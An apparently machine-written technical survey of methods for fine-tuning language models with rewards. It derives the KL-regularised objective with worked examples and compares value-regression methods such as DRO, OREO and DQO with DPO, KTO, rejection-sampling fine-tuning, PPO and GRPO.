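# Offline training of a policy together with a value function, compared with preference methods and online reinforcement learning

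## What is being compared, and what would it mean for one method to win?

Offline training of a policy together with a value function fine-tunes a large language model on a fixed set of responses that already have scores. The policy is the language model itself, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The value is the score attainable from a given prompt or partly written response, and a second network learns to estimate it from the same data. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method, DRO (Direct Reward Optimisation), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Two others, DQO and OREO, appeared later that year. Newer related methods such as A*-PO, TBRM and OAPL don't use a second network, and they collect new responses.

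The established alternatives are preference methods (DPO and KTO), supervised training on a model's own correct answers (rejection-sampling fine-tuning), and online reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO), in which the model keeps generating new responses while it trains. Most of these methods have the same target, at least in theory.

### The shared objective

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward, a number that scores the response. In chat the reward often comes from a model trained on human judgements. In mathematics a short program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. Training for reward alone is risky, because the policy may come to exploit errors in a learned reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, π_ref, which is typically the model as it stood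 before this stage of training. This gives the KL-regularised objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy π. The KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The coefficient β, which Richemond and colleagues write as τ, sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement. Training on human preferences and training on checkable answers share this form and differ only in where the reward comes from, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states explicitly.

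For any one prompt the problem has an exact solution. The optimal policy takes each response's probability under the reference policy and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The highest score the objective can reach at that prompt is the optimal value:

V*(x) = β ln E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

Here E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses, and exp(V*(x)/β) is the constant that makes the optimal probabilities add up to one.

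Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 25% of the time, with reward 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.5. A correct response gets the weight exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39 and a wrong one the weight 1. The average weight is 0.25 × 7.39 + 0.75 ≈ 2.60, so V* = 0.5 × ln 2.60 ≈ 0.477. The optimal policy solves the problem with probability 0.25 × 7.39 / 2.60, or about 71%. Its average reward is 0.71, and subtracting a penalty of 0.23 for departing from the reference leaves 0.477. Higher accuracy would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always solved the problem would get reward 1 but a penalty of at least 0.69, leaving at most 0.31. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves the problem more than 99.9% of the time and V* rises to 0.86. As β grows, V* falls towards 0.25, the reference policy's average reward.

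Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives an identity on which much of the later work depends:

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.477 = 0.523 for a correct response and −0.477 for a wrong one. The left-hand side should equal these values, so correct responses should become more likely than they were and wrong ones less likely. Value-regression methods such as DRO fit a policy to this equation, so they need a value for V*.

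Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, since the calculation runs over every possible response. PPO and GRPO optimise surrogates that only approximate the objective. A dataset may also lack the responses that the optimal policy would produce most often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model gives almost every response some probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the formula's optimal policy at β = 0.05 solves it more than 99% of the time, but a training set with a few dozen samples for that prompt will almost certainly contain no correct answer.

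### The rival methods

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid V* altogether. DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. It assumes that the preferred response y_w beats the rejected response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. The identity above allows each reward to give way to a log ratio plus V*(x). Since V* depends on the prompt alone, it appears in both rewards, and the subtraction removes it:

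r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

In the example, 0.523 − (−0.477) = 1, which is the gap in reward, and this can be calculated without knowing the figure 0.477 beforehand. DPO can therefore train the policy as a classifier of pairs, without a value function or a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Failed responses also contribute to learning, and the policy generates nothing during training.

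Many records contain only one response, as when a user gives an answer a thumbs-up and never sees another. With no second response to subtract, V* stays in the equation. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives a method of the same name from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The method uses single responses labelled good or bad, and compares each one with a reference point shared by all the prompts in a small batch. It estimates that point by pairing each prompt with the response to a different prompt, so KTO too avoids generation during training. It makes bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same V* for every prompt in the batch, which is false in general. For example, at β = 0.5 a problem with a 25% success rate has V* ≈ 0.48, and one with a 90% success rate has V*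 ≈ 0.95. How much this hurts performance is an empirical question, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest of the five. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each training question, removed near-duplicates and any with wrong answers or faulty calculations, and fine-tuned on the rest together with the original data. This raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.9% to 41.7%. Where no program can check the answer, people or a preference model can rank the samples and keep the best. Patel (2025) sets out this version step by step in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*. Either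 way, the method needs only prompts and a filter. The model generates its responses before training, unless the developer repeats the cycle with the improved model. The policy learns nothing from the rejected responses, which is the main complaint in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026).

PPO needs prompts and a source of reward, and the policy writes new responses throughout training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its clipped objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous level in one update. In a language model, each action is a token. A value network estimates the reward still to come at each token, and the policy makes tokens more or less likely depending on whether the outcome was better or worse than that estimate, so it also learns from failed responses. The value network is typically about as large as the policy,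 which adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives both reasons for replacing it.

The replacement was GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In the basic version, every token in a response gets that response's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage is meaningful only relative to the other responses in its group. A group gives no signal if its answers are all right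 or all wrong. With groups of eight, this happens about 10% of the time for a problem that the policy solves one time in four, and about 92% of the time for a problem that it solves one time in a hundred.

### What a head-to-head result mixes together

When GRPO scores far above DPO, the algorithm may not be the only cause. The two runs usually also differ in the form of the feedback, whether anything estimates a value, how finely training assigns credit, and the age of the data. Assigning credit means working out which parts of a response caused its success or failure. Response-level methods treat the whole response as one action, while token-level methods give each token its own value. Data are on-policy if the current policy wrote them and off-policy if an older or different policy did. A method is offline if its dataset never changes. The table shows the usual form of each method, with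 DRO-V, the version of DRO that trains a value network, for comparison.

| Method | Feedback | Value estimate | Credit | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferred and rejected pairs | None; it cancels | Response | Fixed |
| KTO | Good or bad label on one response | One reference point per batch | Response | Fixed |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Correctness check | None | Response | Sampled once, before training |
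| PPO | Score for each response | Network, for the current policy | Token | Current or very recent policy |
| GRPO | Scores for a group of responses | Group average, for the current policy | Response, in the basic version | Current or very recent policy |
| DRO-V | Score for each response | Network, for the optimal policy | Response | Fixed |

"Value" refers to two different quantities here. PPO and GRPO estimate what the current policy achieves, leaving the penalty aside. In the example, this is 0.25 at the start of training. The value-regression methods estimate what the optimal policy would achieve, which is 0.477.

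An experiment on causal inference problems shows how several differences between methods can be mixed together. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model in several ways after a short supervised warm-up. Compared with the warmed-up model, DPO gained 1.4 percentage points, KTO 6.4, PPO 41.1 and GRPO 42.5. The loss function is only one possible cause of the large gap between the offline and online methods. DPO and KTO trained on good and bad responses written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas PPO and GRPO used the trained model's own attempts. Some of the "bad" responses were not wrong, because when DeepSeek-R1 always answered a problem correctly, a verbose or incomplete solution was used as the negative. The KL coefficient also differed, at 0.1 for DPO and KTO, 0.001 for PPO and 0 for GRPO. PPO and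 GRPO, which differ mainly in whether they use a value network, finished 1.4 points apart.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. *DeepSeekMath* compared ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a version that kept sampling from the current policy, using the same filter and loss. The two performed about equally early on, but the version with fresh data later did clearly better, as one would expect if the stored samples had grown stale. GRPO did better still, but that comparison is harder to interpret because GRPO also penalised poor answers and took its scores from a learned reward model rather than a correctness rule.

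Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning under more closely matched conditions. Both methods used the same prompts, answer checker and base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on a synthetic counting task. Rejection sampling got 27 tuning runs and GRPO got none. In the main comparison, GRPO reached 77.8% on held-out problems and rejection sampling reached 66.9%, a gap of 10.9 points. The base model sometimes solved and sometimes failed each of the prompts in that comparison, so the gap can't be explained solely by GRPO ignoring groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. Three rounds of resampling from the improved model closed 3.2 points of the gap, or about 30%. The remaining 7.7 points can't be confidently attributed to learning from failures, because GRPO refreshed its data 300 times in the same comparison. The 30% is only a rough estimate,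 since the experiment used one task family, one small model and three random seeds.

Tuning can distort a comparison too. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, so using the same rate for both will put at least one at a disadvantage. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used the same hyperparameters for models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to keep the results comparable, and acknowledges that they may not suit every size.

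### What counts as winning

For problems with checkable answers, the obvious measure is accuracy, which comes in two kinds. Avg@k is the mean accuracy over k samples per problem, and Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. A method can raise one without changing the other. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised Avg@8 from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of a 100-problem subset and the GRPO models solved about 96%, a difference within the margin of error. GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. For chat and summaries, where no program can check the answer, researchers usually report a win rate, which is how often a human or a strong model prefers the new response to a baseline.

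Accuracy for a given KL divergence is a stricter test. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily an improvement if it comes with a much larger KL divergence, so they compared curves of reward against KL over 22 training runs. Similarly, the always-correct policy in the 25% example has the higher accuracy but scores at most 0.31 on the objective, against 0.477. The test matters most when the reward is a learned model, because the model's errors become more likely as the policy's outputs move away from those it was trained on. Many researchers care less about KL divergence when an answer checker provides the reward. Chaudhry ran GRPO with no KL penalty, as did Chen and colleagues.

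Methods with similar accuracy can still differ in training time and memory use. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy, KL divergence, training time and peak memory in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. On their 7-billion-parameter model, PPO and GRPO both took about 20 hours and scored 74.4% and 73.2% on the MATH500 benchmark, but PPO used 93% of the available GPU memory and GRPO used 78%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, memory use was nearly equal, but PPO took 11 hours and GRPO took 15. Such figures depend heavily on settings. For example, GRPO sampled two responses per prompt in these runs, compared with 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Offline methods also rely on stored responses that someone had to generate and score. Leaving this work out of the training time unfairly favors the offline method if the data were made for the purpose, but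 is fair if the data already existed.

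## How does each method obtain and use a value?

All six value-regression methods start from the identity r(x, y) − V*(x) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). With a trained policy and an estimated value in place of π* and V*, the gap between the two sides becomes an error to minimise. DRO squares the gap and averages it over the stored data:

L(π, V) = ½ E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

The average is over stored prompts and the responses that a policy μ generated for them. This policy may be the reference policy, another model or a mixture of several.

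Richemond and colleagues prove that π* and V* make this loss zero, and that no other pair does if μ and π_ref can produce the same responses. A loss of zero means that π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/β) for every response y, and these probabilities add up to one only when V(x) = V*(x).

A real dataset constrains V less tightly. If a prompt has only one stored response, the policy can fit almost any V(x) exactly by changing the probability of that response and making up the difference on responses that aren't in the dataset. Using one network to predict values for many similar prompts is then the main thing that keeps V reasonable.

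### DRO-V: two networks and a fixed dataset

DRO-V trains a policy network and a separate value network, and keeps a frozen copy of the reference policy. At each step, it draws a batch of stored prompts, responses and rewards. It computes V(x) and the log ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for each example, then updates both networks by gradient descent.

For one example, the gradient for the value network is

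(V(x) − r(x, y) + β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) · ∇V(x)

and the gradient for the policy is

−β · [(r(x, y) − V(x)) · ∇log π(y|x) − (β/2) · ∇(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

The value update moves V(x) towards the reward minus β times the log ratio. The policy update has two parts. The first makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds V(x) and less likely if it falls short. The second pulls the log ratio back towards zero, acting as the KL penalty. In practice, Richemond and colleagues divide the policy gradient by β, which they found works better.

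The two networks have to converge together. For the problem that the reference policy solves 25% of the time, with β = 0.5 and data generated by the reference policy, the log ratios all start at zero, so the value network first learns the average reward, 0.25. As the policy changes, the average of the value network's targets rises to 0.25 + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). When the policy reaches its optimum of 71%, that average reaches V*, which is 0.477.

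In most policy-gradient methods, the value V subtracted from the reward is only a baseline, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because ∇log π(y|x), averaged over the policy's own responses, equals the gradient of their total probability. That total is always one, so its gradient is zero. Over responses from a different policy, the average of ∇log π(y|x) is usually not zero, so subtracting V changes the average gradient.

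In the example, the size of the bias can be calculated by treating "correct" and "wrong" as the only two responses, with one adjustable number (a logit) controlling the balance between them. When the policy has reached a 50% success rate but the data still reflect the reference policy's 25%, the reward term raises the logit by 0.125, the value term raises it by another 0.119, and the pull towards the reference policy lowers it by 0.119. Without V, the reward term and the pull almost cancel, and training settles at a success rate of about 51% instead of 71%.

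Setting V to the wrong number has a similarly harmful effect. The mean reward, 0.25, is an easy value to choose by mistake because PPO's and GRPO's baselines estimate it at the start of training. With V = 0.25, the identity requires a correct response to have probability 0.25 × exp(0.75/0.5) ≈ 1.12 and a wrong one to have probability 0.75 × exp(−0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.455. The first probability exceeds 1, so no distribution can satisfy both requirements. The policy that minimises the squared error solves the problem about 60% of the time.

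Richemond and colleagues bound the harm in general. Write V^π(x) for the value that best fits a given policy, and let π be the policy that results from training against a fixed, imperfect V. For every response,

|log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) · max |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where the maximum is over responses. The bound shrinks as V improves. It also shrinks as the policy approaches μ, because the last factor goes to zero when the policy and the data agree. An accurate value therefore matters most when the data are far off-policy.

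V can also be eliminated without a value network. Substituting the best-fitting value for the current policy into the loss leaves the variance, across responses to the same prompt, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Computing this variance requires at least two responses per prompt. With exactly two, V cancels as it does in DPO, and the loss compares the difference in log ratios with the difference in rewards. For datasets with one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues tried a policy-only version, DRO-P, which takes the variance across the prompts in a batch. DRO-P therefore uses a shared reference point like KTO's, and it was less competitive than DRO-V.

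### From whole responses to tokens

DRO-V learns one value for each prompt. OREO and DQO also learn values for partial responses. Write s_t for the prompt plus the tokens written so far, a_t for the next token, and r_t for the reward at that token, which is usually zero until the last one. The optimal policy and value satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

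By the equation, the optimal policy gives any token before the last a higher probability than the reference policy does exactly when that token raises the attainable value. Suppose the 25% problem has two possible opening tokens, A and B, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. It then succeeds 40% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. At β = 0.5, V* is 0.477 at the prompt, 0.634 after A and 0.247 after B. The optimal policy therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to 68% and lowers that of B to 32%.

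A response that opens with B can still be correct. The sum of β times the log ratio over its tokens must then be 0.523, as for any correct response. The soft Bellman equation splits this total into −0.230 for B and +0.753 for the later tokens that made the solution correct. A response-level loss constrains only the total. It would still lead to the same optimal policy if the data contained every possible response, but a few dozen samples give it much less information. The token-level equation adds a constraint at each position, though these constraints are only as accurate as the learned values in them.

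#### OREO

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, add up the soft Bellman equation from token t to the end of the response. The intermediate values cancel, leaving V*(s_t) equal to the rewards still to come minus the penalties still to come. Write ℓ_t for β log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)), T for the number of tokens, and R for the final reward. OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization) trains its value network on

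(1/T) Σ_t (V(s_t) − R + Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i)²

and its policy on

(1/T) Σ_t (V(s_t) − R + ℓ_t + sg[Σ_{i>t} ℓ_i])² + α · L_reg

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means the optimiser uses the number inside the brackets but treats it as a constant. Each token's probability therefore receives a gradient from only one error, and the updates have the same scale throughout the response. Otherwise, the last token's probability would receive a gradient from the error at every position, while the first token's probability would receive one only from the error at its own position.

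In this loss, the stored outcome minus later penalties is the estimate of the value after a token, and the value network estimates the value before it. At the start of training, a well-fitted network would give 0.25 at the prompt and 0.10 after B. In a correct response that opens with B, the target for B's ℓ is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which makes B more likely. But only 10% of the stored responses that open with B are correct, so the average target over all of them is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, and B becomes less likely overall. Because a single outcome is noisy, credit assignment in OREO depends on many responses with the same or similar openings.

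The last term, L_reg, is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's next-token distributions, averaged over positions in the stored responses. Wang and colleagues add it to stabilise training, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.03. The squared error already contains a penalty for departing from the reference policy, so the extra term moves the solution slightly closer to the reference policy than π* is.

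Wang and colleagues also define two variants. Step-level OREO treats each line or sentence of reasoning as one action, and response-level OREO trains the policy only on the error at the prompt.

OREO can also use the value network after training to choose among possible steps or actions. In mathematics, it can keep B partial solutions, generate B possible next steps for each, and retain the B highest-valued candidates of the resulting B². In household tasks, where the model can't predict how its surroundings will respond, OREO samples several actions and takes the one with the highest value.

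#### DQO

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, reach a very similar method from soft actor-critic, an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic learns a Q-function, which gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. It would normally need three networks, for the policy, Q and V. DQO (Direct Q-function Optimization) saves one of them by defining Q(s, a) as β log π(a|s) + V(s), so that the policy network and the value network together determine Q. The basic loss for both networks is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation at a single token:

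(V(s_t) + ℓ_t − r_t − V(s_{t+1}))²

A one-token error has a practical weakness. The target for V(s_t) is mostly the network's own prediction one token later, and early in training that prediction may be far off. News of whether the answer was correct enters at the last token and has to work its way back. DQO therefore replaces the next value with a λ-return, which blends observed outcomes with predicted values. First define the n-step return, which follows the stored response for n tokens and then relies on the value network:

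G_n(s_t) = Σ (r_i − ℓ_i) over the next n tokens + V(s_{t+n})

The λ-return is then

G^λ(s_t) = (1 − λ) · [G_1(s_t) + λ G_2(s_t) + λ² G_3(s_t) + …]

and stops at the end of the response. With λ = 0 it uses only the one-token return. With λ = 1, by definition, it uses the observed outcome and no predictions. Values just below 1 are further from this extreme than they look: at λ = 0.95, returns that reach more than 100 tokens ahead have less than 1% of the weight. Ji and colleagues got their best results at λ = 1 and used it in their main experiments.

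The other addition is importance sampling. The value of a policy is an average over that policy's own continuations, but the stored continuations came from the reference policy. DQO corrects for this by multiplying the errors in each response by a weight:

w = min(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), e)

where e ≈ 2.72. The optimiser treats w as a constant. In the example, once the policy is optimal, a correct response has a ratio of 2.85, which the cap reduces to 2.72, and a wrong one has a ratio of 0.385. Failed responses thus count for less and less as the policy learns to avoid them.

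The cap is necessary because the ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the ratio is about 145. Capping prevents a few responses from dominating the gradient, but the reweighted data no longer represent the current policy exactly. The weights also require the probabilities of the policy that generated the data. Ji and colleagues generated their own data from the reference policy, so they had these probabilities, but a log of user feedback on responses from unknown models would not include them. The losses of DRO-V and OREO don't need these probabilities.

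#### How the three are related

Ji and colleagues point out that if DQO treats the whole response as a single action, its basic loss, before it adds importance weights, becomes DRO's. There is then only one value, V(x), and no next state to predict.

DQO and OREO have the same losses, apart from how they average over tokens, if DQO uses λ = 1 and drops its importance weights and OREO drops L_reg. With λ = 1, DQO's λ-return after token t is the final reward minus all later penalties, with no gradient passing through it. OREO constructs the same target with its stop-gradient. Since Ji and colleagues used λ = 1, the main differences in practice are DQO's importance weights and OREO's KL term.

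Wang and colleagues instead say that the two methods agree when DQO has neither importance sampling nor λ-returns and OREO has neither the KL term nor the stop-gradient. This doesn't match the published equations. Without λ-returns, DQO uses one-token targets that include V(s_{t+1}), whereas OREO's targets run to the end of the response. Their description may refer to an earlier version of DQO.

### Methods without a value network

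#### A*-PO

Brantley and colleagues rely on the fact that V* is an average over the reference policy's responses, which sampling can estimate. In the first stage of A*-PO, the reference policy writes N responses to each training prompt, and the algorithm computes

V̂*(x) = β ln((1/N) Σ exp(r(x, y_i)/β))

The reference policy never changes, so one value estimate per prompt can be used throughout training, whereas PPO and GRPO have to keep updating their estimates. Sampling also needs no gradients, so it can run in parallel on fast inference software.

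Brantley and colleagues used N = 8. For the 25% problem at β = 0.5, two correct responses out of eight give exactly 0.477, one gives 0.29, and three give 0.61. About 10% of the time, none are correct and the estimate is zero. An optional step removes prompts whose samples all failed. The estimate is too low on average because the logarithm reduces high averages more than it raises low ones. Brantley and colleagues show that this bias falls quickly as N grows if the reference policy's success rate isn't close to zero.

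In the second stage, the current policy writes one new response to each prompt in a batch, and the algorithm takes a small number of gradient steps on

(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − V̂*(x)))²

A*-PO then repeats this with a new batch from the updated policy. Its loss is DRO's, up to a factor of ½, with the sampled estimate V̂* in place of the value network. The important difference is that A*-PO's second stage uses on-policy data, so the average of ∇log π(y|x) is zero at the first gradient step on each batch. At that step V̂* is only a baseline, and an error in it adds noise but no bias. This helps because Brantley and colleagues compute V̂* with a larger β than they use in the loss. Results for A*-PO are not evidence for purely offline training, because its fresh responses largely remove the problem that makes an accurate value so important in DRO-V.

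#### TBRM

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, read the value off the policy itself. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

log π(a|s) = logit(s, a) − log Σ exp(logit(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all tokens a′. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training on text therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, and TBRM uses this spare number to hold the value. It defines V_θ(s) as log Σ exp(logit(s, a′)), which should come to equal V*(s)/β. In the example, this means that V_θ should reach 0.477/0.5 ≈ 0.954 at the prompt. No second network is necessary, although Richemond and colleagues found that sharing parameters between policy and value hurt DRO-V.

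An older technique, Bellman residual minimisation, squares the error at each token separately. TBRM adds up the errors along the response and squares the total. Every intermediate value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value at the prompt survives:

(V_θ(x) − r(x, y)/β + log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²

This is DRO's error divided by β, with the sign reversed. It needs a reward only for the complete response.

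Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can approach the optimal policy using data from any other policy, if the network can represent the optimal Q-function. The guarantee weakens as the data cover fewer of the states and tokens that trained policies might visit. Although the loss is defined on whole responses, the guarantee depends on token-by-token differences in coverage rather than on ratios of whole-response probabilities, which can grow exponentially with length. The main experiments do not test this offline guarantee, because the current policy generated one or four new responses per prompt at each training step.

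#### OAPL

Large training systems often run two copies of a model, one that generates responses and one that receives gradient updates. The generating copy tends to lag behind, and the two can give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, because they run on different software. Many developers correct for these differences with importance weights. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective instead. Its method, OAPL, penalises departure from the lagged generating copy, π_lag, whereas the other five methods penalise departure from a fixed reference policy.

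The lagged copy writes a group of responses to each prompt. OAPL estimates V* from the group with A*-PO's formula, and then trains the policy on those same responses by minimising

Σ_i (β log(π(y_i|x)/π_lag(y_i|x)) − (r(x, y_i) − V̂*(x)))²

After a set number of updates, OAPL copies the trained weights to the generating model, discards the stored responses and starts again. Discarding them ensures that each estimate of V* uses samples from a single policy, which is also the policy in the penalty. The algorithm does not use importance weights.

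It also doesn't use the clipping found in PPO and GRPO. Ritter and colleagues point out that clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after the two policies match, and can't pull the policy back if that step was too large. A squared error can pull it back, because the gradient reverses direction when the policy overshoots the target.

The group estimate depends on β in the same way as V*. It is close to the group's mean reward (GRPO's baseline) when β is large, and close to the group's highest reward when β is small. If two of eight responses are correct, the estimate can therefore fall anywhere between 0.25 and 1.

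Updating the lagged copy also changes what OAPL optimises over a full run. In the 25% example, one complete round at β = 0.5 would raise the success rate to 71%, and a second would raise it to 95%. A single round from the original model at β = 0.25 would give the same result. If every round reached its optimum, k rounds would be equivalent to one round with β divided by k. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but sets no fixed limit on its distance from the original model.

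The table classifies the methods as their developers ran them in their main experiments.

| Method | Value network? | Source of the value | Level of the loss | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | Yes | Network, one value per prompt | Response | Fixed |
| DQO | Yes | Network, a value for each partial response | Token | Fixed |
| OREO | Yes | Network, a value for each partial response | Token, with step and response variants | Fixed |
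| A*-PO | No | N samples per prompt from the reference policy | Response | Fresh, from the current policy |
| TBRM | No | The policy's own logits at the prompt | Response | Fresh, from the current policy |
| OAPL | No | A group of samples from the lagged copy | Response | Refreshed at intervals, from the lagged copy |

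## Does learning a value help with scored chat responses?

Richemond and colleagues designed DRO for user logs, in which a prompt usually has a single rated response. Their main experiment, from May 2024, used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several numerically scored responses to each prompt. They treated every response as a separate example and rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. The policies were T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Both were already instruction-tuned, and these starting models also served as the reference policies.

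KTO was the only baseline for DRO-V. To compare two policies, Richemond and colleagues generated responses from both to the same test prompts and used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to pick the better response to each prompt. They averaged the results over five folds of 1,000 prompts.

| Win rate | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
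| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO-V beat KTO at both model sizes, 770M and 3B. In the direct comparisons, the standard deviation across folds was at most one percentage point, so the choice of test prompts doesn't explain the result. That figure doesn't measure variation between training runs. DRO-V's lead was smaller at 3B, but model size may not be the reason, because the 3B models also trained for half as many steps and reused the β values from the 770M models.

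Richemond and colleagues did not run DPO, rejection-sampling fine-tuning or any online method. DPO would have been feasible, since UltraFeedback has several scored responses per prompt, and *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) uses about 64,000 preference pairs from it. KTO is also a doubtful stand-in for DPO, because a method could beat KTO and still lose to DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO, but the MIPO paper lists KTO behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a strong model compares responses with a baseline's. KTO scored 33.1% to DPO's 40.3% on Llama-3-8B, and 13.1% to 15.1% on Mistral-7B.

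### Other differences between DRO-V and KTO

Besides using a value network, DRO-V differed from KTO by training on the full scores, whereas KTO needs responses labelled good or bad. Richemond and colleagues labelled a response good if its score exceeded the average of its training batch of 32 examples. Responses 0.1 and 2 standard deviations above the average would usually both be labelled good, although DRO-V would treat them very differently.

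The labels were also noisy because the average changed from batch to batch. A response 0.1 standard deviations above the dataset's average would count as good in about 71% of random batches and as bad in the rest. Since each batch mixed prompts, a mediocre response to an easy prompt could count as good while the best response to a hard prompt counted as bad.

Running DRO-V on the same labels would separate the effect of the value network from that of the scores, and would be closer to the intended use. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would give it no finer scores to learn from, so DRO-V's advantage over KTO might be smaller.

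Tuning is a less likely explanation. Richemond and colleagues tried three values of β for each method on the 770M model, and measured win rates against the starting model:

| β | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

Richemond and colleagues present DRO-V's value of 1.0 as a default chosen without a search. It was also the best of the three values tested, so searching over them would not have improved DRO-V's result. KTO did best at the largest value and might have improved further beyond it. Still, DRO-V's worst setting beat KTO's best. The learning rate's effect on the comparison is less clear. DRO-V's win rate barely changed between 0.00005 and 0.0005, but Richemond and colleagues report no similar sweep for KTO.

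The choice of checkpoints probably made the win rates against the starting model somewhat too high. Richemond and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and kept the one that did best against the starting model, out of up to 20 per run at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. The best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so it overstates how good the checkpoint is unless the checkpoint is tested again on new prompts. They selected checkpoints the same way for both methods, so this should matter less for the direct comparison.

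Richemond and colleagues say that their study is limited in scale and number of tasks, and that the method needs broader tests on the largest models.

### Ways to avoid the value network

Four later papers test methods for scored or labelled responses against DPO or DRO-V in chat, but none compares against both. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) left DRO out of *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* because training two networks together is less simple and stable, and because DRO had no open implementation. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (April 2026) still used KTO as a main baseline for learning from single labelled responses, and added DPO where pairs were available, but did not include DRO.

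Most of the newer methods keep DRO's regression but find V* another way. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, CoPG, which is designed for two scored responses to the same prompt. Its loss is equivalent to the two-response version of DRO's loss, in which V* cancels.

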